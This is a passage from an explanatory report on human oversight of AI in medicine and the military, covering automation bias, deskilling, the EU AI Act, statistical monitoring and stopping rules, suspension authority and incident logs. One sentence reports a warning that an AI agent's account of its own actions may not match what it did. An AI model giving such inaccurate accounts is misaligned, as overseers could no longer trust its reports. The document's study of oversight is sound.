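| A manageable workload | She has a full list of her own patients | The operator is watching 15 drones, and three ask at once |

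The person must also be willing to act, because someone can have everything listed in the table and still go along with the machine to avoid trouble. Gaube and colleagues include this willingness among their preconditions for oversight.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system classifies objects on radar partly by how they move, and it labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators saw what looked like a missile coming towards them, sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

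The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, because they covered models from around the world rather than the ones Iraq might have had. The operators were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left them with a poorer picture of the airspace. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

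The operators had the authority to hold fire but no evidence that the label was wrong. To overrule it, they would have had to decide within a minute to risk their lives on a hunch.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. In this war, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Mislabelling one sortie in 10,000 as a missile would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

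The task force sensibly wanted operators to have more involvement and control, but another person looking at the same label would have helped little on 23 March. A working data link to other units would probably have helped more, because it might have shown a friendly aircraft on its way home.

### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

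The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One team found both patterns using the same set-up. In classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine, though this remains a hypothesis.

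This is moderately encouraging for deferral, because a well-set rule hands over the cases where the human is more likely to be right, and combinations did best in those cases. But most of the experiments did not test deferral. In over 95% of the systems, the person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a benefit.

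Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Performance was better when the person and the AI divided the work, which slightly favours deferral, but Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

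Every paper had to pass peer review first, so most of the models in them are probably older than those on sale in late 2026. If the pattern holds, better models will more often outperform the people overseeing them, and a person with the last word will more often make the decision worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial that already shows something like this. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

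### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

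| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the harm because it compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap exists because good advice helped. The system was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

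People can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at those cases less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

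This finding matters for a tool that clears scans by itself. A radiologist who re-reads a sample of cleared scans knows that the tool found nothing, so she may miss the bleeds the sample is meant to reveal. The hospital could hide the tool's result and mix the sample with ordinary scans.

Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In another trial in the same review, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model about six cases. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice available to one group on three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course might still have helped.

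Some evidence also comes from actual patient care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. About 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

Asking for the person's own answer first might reduce the damage. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares readers' accuracy on X-ray images before and after they saw AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or 9.6 among students. These losses look much smaller than the gaps in the mammography experiment, perhaps because the readers had already committed to an answer, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

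Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that other options include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for the first two is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference, but in the 2026 one, explanations were associated with better human performance.

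### Loss of skill

A person who takes over only the difficult cases may gradually lose the ability to decide them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The centres then switched the tool on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

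In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool (145 of 648). The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors may have come to rely on the tool, but they were also much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme, the centres took more patients from the waiting list, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested, in comments carried by Science Media Centre Spain, that this workload could explain the drop. Detection with the tool on was 25.3%, also below the earlier level, though that difference could be due to chance.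 Either a heavier workload or a real loss of skill would lower detection both with and without the tool, so these figures can't show which caused the drop.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after using the tool was no better or worse than their rate before.

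The trial is reassuring but does not rule out a fairly large effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but it followed only six doctors.

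The doctors in the colonoscopy research all kept doing the whole procedure. A radiologist whose tool clears most scans by itself will read far fewer of them, which probably threatens her skill more than working alongside a tool would. Panels should plan for this possible loss of skill even though the colonoscopy evidence is unsettled.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. According to Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's legal summary in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the developer decides which measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer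 must then choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

These duties cover skill, authority and information fairly well. How well they cover time and workload depends mostly on what "effectively" and "support" turn out to mean. The Act sets no minimum time per decision, no maximum caseload and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

The duties also don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The earlier date is for stand-alone uses such as hiring. The later one is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, so it would apply to the CT tool. The Act excludes military systems.

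In February 2026, while the EU was still considering the delay, Laux gave part of the reason for it on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were missing, and an international standard on human oversight was far from finished. He also worries about what the standards will measure. A company could give an overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box to show that it has instructed her. It would have to test her afterwards to know whether the instructions work, which Laux admits is slow and costly.

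### Oversight in name only

Ben Green, whose proposal for testing oversight Laux had earlier adopted, is more critical of such rules. In a 2022 article he reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without making them safe. Laux says in the podcast that studies suggest people trust an AI system more when they hear a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

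Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to classify her correctly while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the pedestrian's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

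Operators sometimes deserve blame, as when a driver crashes while watching television instead of the road. Htin argues that people who monitor a mostly reliable machine predictably stop paying attention. Even so, the driver could have prevented that crash, but only the company could have redesigned the job for all its drivers. Official inquiries don't always blame the operator. The British board's findings on the Tornado dealt largely with the missile criteria, the training and the missing equipment.

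Defenders of human oversight can also argue that a mediocre overseer is better than none. A radiologist who catches 30% of a tool's errors prevents some harm. This argument holds only if the hospital would have used the same tool in the same way without her. If the panel approved a weaker tool because she would be checking it, patients may be worse off, as Green argues.

The AI Act puts its duties on developers and deployers, not on the individual overseer, so it doesn't require anyone to blame her. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets the conditions for moral responsibility, including control and knowledge. If they are right, a company can't consistently say that its operator lacked the means to prevent an accident and also blame her for it.

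Green and Elish seem right about untested oversight, but their argument is much weaker when the overseer has shown, on realistic cases, that she catches the system's errors.

### What a panel can require before approval

The first requirement is to measure override accuracy, meaning how often people correct the system when it is wrong and how often they leave it alone when it is right. The override rate alone is a poor measure of either. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrules it 100 times. If 40 of those overrides fix errors and 60 replace correct answers with wrong ones, total errors rise from 50 to 70, even though the reviewer caught 80% of the tool's mistakes.

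Measuring this takes test cases with known answers, because the system's real errors are rare and often come to light late. The panel can mix these cases into ordinary work, as airport security services do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of bags. Some should be cases where the tool wrongly found nothing. A handful of cases isn't enough, since even 60 give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 48 of 60 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between 68% and 88%. Test cases must never delay a real patient's care or enter a real record.

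The panel should also test how much time operators need to take over. Suppose half of the operators in simulations reach a sound decision within 40 seconds, and one in 20 needs more than 90. If the system gives them 45 seconds, the median operator will decide in time, but nearly half will not. The panel should base the minimum notice on the slower operators and include interruptions in the simulations. If the system can't give that much notice, it needs a safe default instead of a handover.

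Staffing limits should cap how many systems or deferred cases one person handles at once, since a drone operator who does well with one aircraft may do badly with 15.

Practice without the system is harder to prescribe. The Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, so if they lost skill, regular unaided work didn't prevent it. Practice may need feedback, for example a monthly set of unsorted scans with known answers. Htin also wants deployers to rehearse failures, as American railway rules require through training on the limits of automatic train control. Practising with false alarms might have helped the Patriot operators.

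An organisation shouldn't punish someone for a justified override that turns out badly. Htin writes that people blame social workers who use risk scores for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow a biased score. The panel can ask reviewers to record a short reason and have colleagues judge it without knowing the outcome. The same protection should cover a justified decision to accept the system's answer, or staff will overrule it just to be safe. Staff still have to explain themselves, which is compatible with Dratsch's advice to make people feel accountable.

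| Requirement | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Measured override accuracy | Researchers measure it in experiments; *Augmentation or erosion?* calls monitoring override rates an unvalidated proposal |
| Seeded test cases | Experiments show that they reveal automation bias, but not that routine use in hospitals reduces harm |
| Minimum handover time | Supported by accidents such as the Tornado shootdown; no trial of a specific limit for medical AI or weapons |
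| Staffing limits | Supported by queueing models; apparently no trial of a cap |
| Practice without the system | Two colonoscopy studies disagree about loss of skill, and neither tested practice as a remedy |
| No penalty for justified overrides | Apparently untested |

The requirements cost little compared with most of the systems they would apply to, so a panel can adopt them without waiting for trials. But it needs to decide in advance what happens if the overseers fail. More training or fewer cases per person may fix the problem. If the overseers still miss most of the seeded errors, the panel should approve only those uses that would be safe enough with nobody checking the system.

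## Monitoring an approved system and suspending it

Tests before approval show a panel how the system and its overseers performed at that time, so the panel has to keep checking afterwards. It chooses measures, samples cases, determines the right answer in each, compares the error rate with a limit, and acts if the rate is too high. The panel should set the limit before launch, because members who already know that the system gets 1.5% of cases wrong will easily find reasons to accept 2%.

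Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, lists criteria that a hospital could write down in advance, including worse calibration, more false positives, clinically important missed cases and unacceptable differences between groups of patients. Ngwu leaves the numerical thresholds to each hospital, and a committee will probably argue about those most.

### What to measure

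| Measure | When the panel can see it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Days to years later, once someone knows the right answer | A good average can hide a rare and deadly kind of error |
| Deferral rate | The same day | It can fall because the tool's confidence scores have crept up, with no gain in accuracy |
| Override rate | The same day | It falls when the tool improves and also when staff stop checking |
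| Subgroup results | Months later, because small groups produce few cases | One error can double the rate in a small group |
| Downstream harm | Months or years later | Patients also get worse for reasons unrelated to the tool |

Deferral and override rates are weak evidence of safety by themselves, but they are easy to collect, and a sudden change is a useful warning. Suppose the CT tool normally defers 10% of scans. In a week with 1,000 scans, it should defer about 100, and chance alone would keep the number between about 72 and 128 in more than 99% of weeks. If it defers 150, someone should find out why. The cause may be a new scanner. This method, statistical process control, comes from factories. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) describes a proposal to use it for medical AI.

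Two monitoring methods don't require knowing the right answer. One tracks how a model's outputs change over time. The other compares the model with two similar models and looks for disagreement. Both can show that something has changed, but neither shows which model is right, and three models with similar training data may well make the same mistake.

Downstream harm needs to be measured separately because an accurate tool can still hurt people. Ngwu's main example is software that reads an electrocardiogram and suggests which patients may have a weak heart and need an ultrasound scan. Ngwu would track how many scans confirm the problem, how long patients wait for those scans, and whether doctors act inappropriately on the software's output. If the ultrasound clinic has a four-month waiting list, the software's main effect may be to worry patients.

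AI agents are harder to monitor because one task can involve dozens of steps. A panel should sample the log of the agent's actions. It can also ask the agent to explain itself, but Reed and colleagues warn that such an explanation has no necessary connection with the truth.

### Finding out the right answer

True outcomes often become known late. A cancer that screening missed may not be found for two years, and by then the hospital may be using a different version of the software. The hospital never learns of other outcomes, as when a patient whose bleed the CT tool missed collapses near another hospital and is taken there.

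The missing outcomes are also mostly the worst ones. A radiologist corrects a wrongly flagged scan within the hour, but a scan the tool wrongly clears may get no further review. A panel that counts only known errors will therefore conclude that the tool is too cautious, and may change the threshold so that it flags fewer scans.

A correct alarm can look false when people respond to it well. If a sepsis tool warns a nurse early and the patient gets antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop the signs that would have confirmed the warning. In war, a mistaken strike can be hard to detect because the unit that fired may be unable to visit the place it hit, and its only video may come from the same sensor that misidentified a bus as a launcher.

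Hospitals often check the AI's answers against the radiologist's written report, treating the report as correct. This works poorly if the radiologist saw the AI's answer first, so a second radiologist should read the sampled scans without seeing the AI's answer or the first report. The hospital can also search its records for patients whose scans the tool cleared and who came back with a bleed within, say, 30 days. If about 70% of patients with a missed bleed return to the same hospital, seven known misses suggest about ten in total. The panel would need regional records to estimate that percentage.

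### What a sample can show

Suppose reviewers check 250 cases, the number Utah requires in each drug group, and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is r, the probability of that result is (1 − r)²⁵⁰. This is 5% when r is about 1.2%, so the panel can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.2%. A system that handles 2,000 cases a day could still make about 24 serious errors a day.

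The upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of error-free cases. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, as in the weapons example, therefore takes 3,000 error-free tests, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single error among the 3,000 raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

These figures hold only if the reviewers notice every error. If they notice 80% of errors, 250 clean reviews rule out only error rates above about 1.5%. The panel can estimate the share of errors that reviewers notice with the same kind of seeded test cases it uses for run-time overseers.

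Small groups of patients are harder to monitor. If 5% of patients have metal implants and the hospital reviews 100 random scans a month, it will review about 60 of theirs in a year. Even if it finds no errors in those 60, the true error rate for these patients could be almost 5%. The hospital therefore has to review more of their scans than a random sample would include.

The panel can also sample scans where errors are likely. Suppose the tool clears 2,000 scans a month and misses ten bleeds, eight of them among the 200 scans with scores just under the threshold. On average, a random sample of 100 cleared scans would contain 0.5 missed bleeds, while a sample of 100 from just under the threshold would contain four. But sampling only near the threshold would leave out errors the tool makes with high confidence, so the panel should keep some random reviews. It also has to weight the results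 so that it doesn't report the 4% error rate near the threshold as the tool's overall rate, which is 0.5%.

### A worked stopping rule

Suppose the panel regards an error rate of 0.5% as acceptable and 2% as unacceptable. Reviewers check 100 random cases each month, and three or more errors trigger action. This rule rarely causes a false alarm, but in most months it fails to flag a system with a 2% error rate. The table compares this rule with two alternatives.

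| Cases reviewed in a month | Errors that trigger action | Chance of an alarm at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of an alarm at a true rate of 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 | 1.4% | 32% |
| 100 | 2 | 9.0% | 60% |
| 400 | 6 | 1.6% | 81% |

Lowering the trigger to two errors catches more failures but would cause about one false alarm a year. A larger sample is much better if the hospital has the staff time. At five minutes a scan, reviewing 400 scans takes about 33 hours a month, compared with about eight hours for 100.

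Counting errors across months takes no extra work. Two errors every month would never trigger the original rule, even though eight errors in 400 cases is a 2% error rate. Suppose the panel instead counts errors over four months and acts as soon as the fifth appears. Either rule would cause a false alarm in 5% to 6% of four-month periods. At a true error rate of 2%, the original rule raises at least one alarm in 79% of those periods, and the cumulative rule does so in 90%.

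The panel shouldn't count errors toward suspension indefinitely, because even two a year would eventually reach the limit. If it uses a long-run average instead, a terrible month after three good years may barely change the figure. Factories often use a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct result. Because the score never drops below zero, a long good record can't cancel out a sudden run of errors.

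If the error rate has risen to 2% in one month out of 20 and is 0.5% in the others, only about 55% of alarms from the original rule reflect a real rise. An alarm is therefore enough to justify having a person check every case straight away, which protects patients and quickly produces more data, but not enough to justify abandoning the system.

The panel should act on some events without waiting for statistics. If it has excluded children from the tool's approved use and the tool clears a child's scan, that one case proves the exclusion has failed. An incident report from a ward can also reveal a problem long before a random sample does.

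### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

Many large medical trials already have a data and safety monitoring board, a standing group that decides when results are bad enough to stop. It usually consists of a few doctors who know the disease and at least one biostatistician, and sometimes an ethicist or a patient representative. Members shouldn't work on the trial or have a financial interest in its result.

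The board sees results for each treatment while the trial is running, but the sponsor and the treating doctors normally don't. If doctors knew that one treatment was slightly ahead after six months, many would stop enrolling patients or switch them to it, and nobody would learn whether the early lead was real.

A charter sets out beforehand when the board will meet and what results should make it consider stopping the trial. The rules have to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a drug has no effect and the board tests for a difference five times, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. One common rule therefore stops a trial early only if a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. Boards often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

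The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows the value of such a board. It gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, including flecainide, which Utah later removed from its AI prescribing list. In 1989, the board recommended stopping flecainide and a similar drug, encainide. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so anyone who measured only that would have judged them a success. A panel that measures only how often doctors agree with an AI could make a similar mistake.

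An AI panel can copy the charter, the preset rules and the independent statistician directly. Other parts of the model carry over less well.

| Clinical trial | AI system in use |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise | There is usually no comparison group unless the panel creates one |
| Staff follow every participant | Many patients disappear from the hospital's records |
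| The treatment stays the same | The software may change every month |
| The trial ends | Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use |
| The board recommends, and the sponsor usually decides | The panel may need the power to stop the system itself |

The most important problem is the lack of a comparison group. If deaths rise after a hospital introduces the CT tool, the cause may be the tool or a bad winter. To get a comparison, the hospital could send a random 10% of scans through the old process for the first year, which seems ethical while nobody knows which process is better.

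The case for secrecy is also much weaker after approval. The vendor shouldn't know which cases the reviewers will sample, but hiding the results from staff and patients would mostly protect the vendor. Radiologists who know the tool has started missing small bleeds can look for them.

### When a change needs a new review

Monitoring results apply to the version that produced them, so the panel has to know which version that was. Ngwu wants hospitals to keep their own record of the installed version instead of relying on the vendor's. This is especially important when the software runs on somebody else's servers. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it and another organisation uses it. An update by a company the hospital has never dealt with could therefore change the hospital's tool. The contract should require notice of such updates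 and let the hospital stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

Ngwu would reassess a system after a new version, a new device, a shift in the patient population or a redesign of the surrounding workflow, with more effort for larger changes. This would be a plausible approach for the CT tool.

| Change | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Security patch | Install it at once and rerun stored test cases the same day |
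| New scanner | Send its scans to radiologists until a silent run is complete |
| Retrained model | Repeat the accuracy tests and return to full human review for a time |
| Use on children | Require a new approval |

Frequent updates make sampling less informative because each version gets fewer reviewed cases. If a vendor releases a new model every month, the hospital has only 100 reviewed cases per version, and even if it finds no errors in them, it can rule out only error rates above about 3%. The panel can recover much of the lost evidence by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 stored scans. If their answers differ on 40 scans, radiologists need to study only those 40 to learn whether the update made the tool better or worse on the stored set. This comparison won't show how the new version handles scans unlike the stored ones.

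Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022. A plan for an AI device describes the intended changes and the tests for them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of the CT tool might plan to retrain it for two more models of scanner, and commit to a set of test scans and a pass mark. The maker can then release the new version without a new application, but only if it passes.

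This is a sensible compromise for software that improves often, but the FDA's approval doesn't show whether the new version works on a particular hospital's patients. The hospital's panel should ask for a copy of the plan and check each release made under it. The mechanism can't currently be used for Doctronic's system, because a plan has to be attached to an FDA authorisation and the system doesn't have one.

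### Who can stop the system

Ngwu argues that governance works only if somebody has the information and the authority to act. The panel should give several named people the power to stop the system at once, so that one is always on duty, and require a larger group to restart it. An unnecessary stop then lasts a few hours, and nobody can quietly switch a faulty system back on.

| Action on the CT tool | Who may take it at once | Who decides what happens next |
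| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore one result | The radiologist | The radiologist |
| Stop clearing scans from one scanner | The clinical lead or the duty radiologist | The clinical lead, who informs the panel |
| Return to the previous version | The clinical lead with the on-call IT engineer | The panel, after tests |
| Suspend the tool | The clinical lead or the duty medical director | The panel |
| Withdraw it permanently | Nobody alone | The panel |

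Rolling back to the previous version is often the quickest fix after a bad update. It works only if the hospital or vendor has kept the old version and it still runs with current equipment. It doesn't help if the problem comes from a change in the patients or scanners rather than in the software.

The law gives some of these powers to outsiders. The FDA can order a recall when a device would probably cause serious harm or death, although companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including this one, don't apply yet.

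A military commander can stop using a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles, but other units may have the same software. Someone above the unit commanders needs the authority and a working channel to warn or stop every unit that uses it. The panel should also keep the criteria for suspension secret, because an enemy who knew that three errors would ground every drone could try to cause them.

### The harm of switching it off

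Suspending a system can also harm people. The CT tool may be helping some patients by moving urgent scans to the front of the queue while harming others by clearing scans that show a bleed. Suppose wrongly cleared scans cause two deaths a month, and faster treatment prevents five. Suspending the whole tool would lead to three more deaths a month. To avoid both harms, the hospital should stop the tool from clearing scans but let it keep moving urgent ones forward.

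This option exists only if engineers built the two functions so that staff can switch them off separately, which the panel should ask about before approval. The panel should also have staff practise working without the tool, since a fallback that nobody has tried in two years may be unavailable when needed. Suspending a tool that clears scans sends more of them to radiologists, and in the earlier queueing example a modest rise in scans quadrupled the delay.

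Switching the tool off also does nothing for the patients it has already cleared. If it cleared 60 scans a day and the fault began three weeks ago, radiologists have 1,260 scans to re-read, or about 105 hours of work at five minutes each. They should start with the patients most likely to have a treatable bleed. A good version log helps because it can show when the fault began.

### How radiologists monitor AI

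Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Most of the AI projects the radiologists described weren't yet in full clinical use. Monitoring usually meant reviewing past cases by hand and comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's report. Automated and statistical methods were much less common.

The radiologists' biggest problems were a lack of time and money, and uncertainty about how to monitor so many different products. Some vendors couldn't monitor their own software in a meaningful way or explain how a hospital should do it. Colleagues often didn't record the AI's errors because it was extra work. Missing demographic data made it hard to check whether a tool worked equally well for different groups.

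The sample is small and probably makes monitoring look better than it is. Chow and colleagues invited 36 radiologists with experience of or interest in AI, and 20 of them declined or didn't reply. The interviewer already knew nine of the 16 participants and worked for a radiology AI company at the time. Ordinary departments may well monitor less. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents weren't comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

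Chow and colleagues recommend starting with periodic manual comparisons and adding other methods over time, with more frequent checks where a failure would be more dangerous. They also suggest that small hospitals share resources through regional networks. This is reasonable advice for tools whose results a radiologist checks anyway. A hospital shouldn't let a tool clear scans by itself until its monitoring goes well beyond periodic manual comparisons.

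National registries could help by pooling cases from many hospitals. If 30 hospitals each reviewed 100 cases a month, they would reach 3,000 in one month. The American College of Radiology has launched a registry to monitor AI performance. The British registry that Chow and colleagues describe is voluntary and records where hospitals use AI but not how well it works.

### The October 2026 audit of Pentagon AI

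The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, on 14 October 2026. According to the review, the Pentagon uses a central office for guidance and leaves each military service or agency to carry it out. GAO examined uses including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

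GAO surveyed ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Nine of the organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but only seven officials said that their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and the other three didn't know. Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use.

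Some of these answers have a fairly innocent explanation, because some projects were at an early stage, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, according to KJZZ. Still, an early stage is the easiest time to plan monitoring, because engineers can build in the logs and the off switches. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, and GAO warns that ten projects can't show how common the problem is across the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Czyz also pointed out that the department's principles, which encourage monitoring, come from a memo and aren't a formal instruction.

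The central office has few people to help. Seven of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division were vacant, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them during a reorganisation. A working council meant to help solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during the gap. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

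The reorganisation may also weaken oversight by changing who the central office reports to. It used to report to the deputy secretary of defense, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology. The under secretary could still insist on good monitoring, but would have to slow some of his own projects to do it.

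GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but hadn't carried out either by 22 October. A charter would be easy to write, and it would help monitoring most if it required each project to name the person who will watch the system after deployment and the person who can switch it off.

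## Recording and reporting incidents

After one group suspends a system, another usually investigates what it did. Investigators rely on a log, a report and often a shared database. The software automatically logs every case, including those that go well. A person writes the report after noticing that something went wrong. The database collects reports from many sites, so investigators can see when, for example, the same fault occurs in six hospitals.

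The software's log rarely includes what happened to the patient, because the software never receives that information. An incident report written without the log relies on memory, and the incident database contains only what people noticed and reported.

### What a stranger needs to know

These records should let someone who has never seen the system reconstruct the event. The table gives an example using an invented case, not based on Doctronic's system. A pregnant woman takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus. The deferral rule sends every pregnant patient to a doctor, but the AI renews her prescription.

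| What to record | Invented entry | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System version | Release 4.2.1, installed 27 February | Log |
| Inputs | Pharmacy record for lisinopril 10 mg. Asked if anything had changed, the patient typed "nope, just expecting in September" | Log |
| Output and confidence | Renew for 90 days, with 97% confidence. The AI coded her answer as "no change in health" | Log |
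| Deferral | None. The pregnancy rule was switched on but didn't trigger | Log |
| What the human saw and did | The reviewing doctor saw the coded answer but not the patient's words, and approved | Log, with the doctor's account in the report |
| Timing | Request on 3 March at 21:14, renewal sent at 21:19, doctor's review on 5 March, lasting 25 seconds | Log |
| Outcome | A midwife stopped the drug on 9 April, and a scan showed too little amniotic fluid | Report |

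If the log held only the coded answer, an investigator would conclude that the patient had hidden her pregnancy. If it left out what was on the doctor's screen, the investigator would probably blame the doctor for missing something the doctor couldn't see. The version number lets engineers run the same words through the previous release and check whether the February update caused the error. The log also has to keep the original output, because a system built on a language model may answer differently the second time.

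The database entry can be much shorter. It needs the version, the drug, the kind of error, the severity and a case number that links it to the log. Without the case number, reports of the same error from the midwife and the pharmacist would look like two events.

The deployer should hold its own copy of the log. Otherwise the developer controls the best evidence about its own product.
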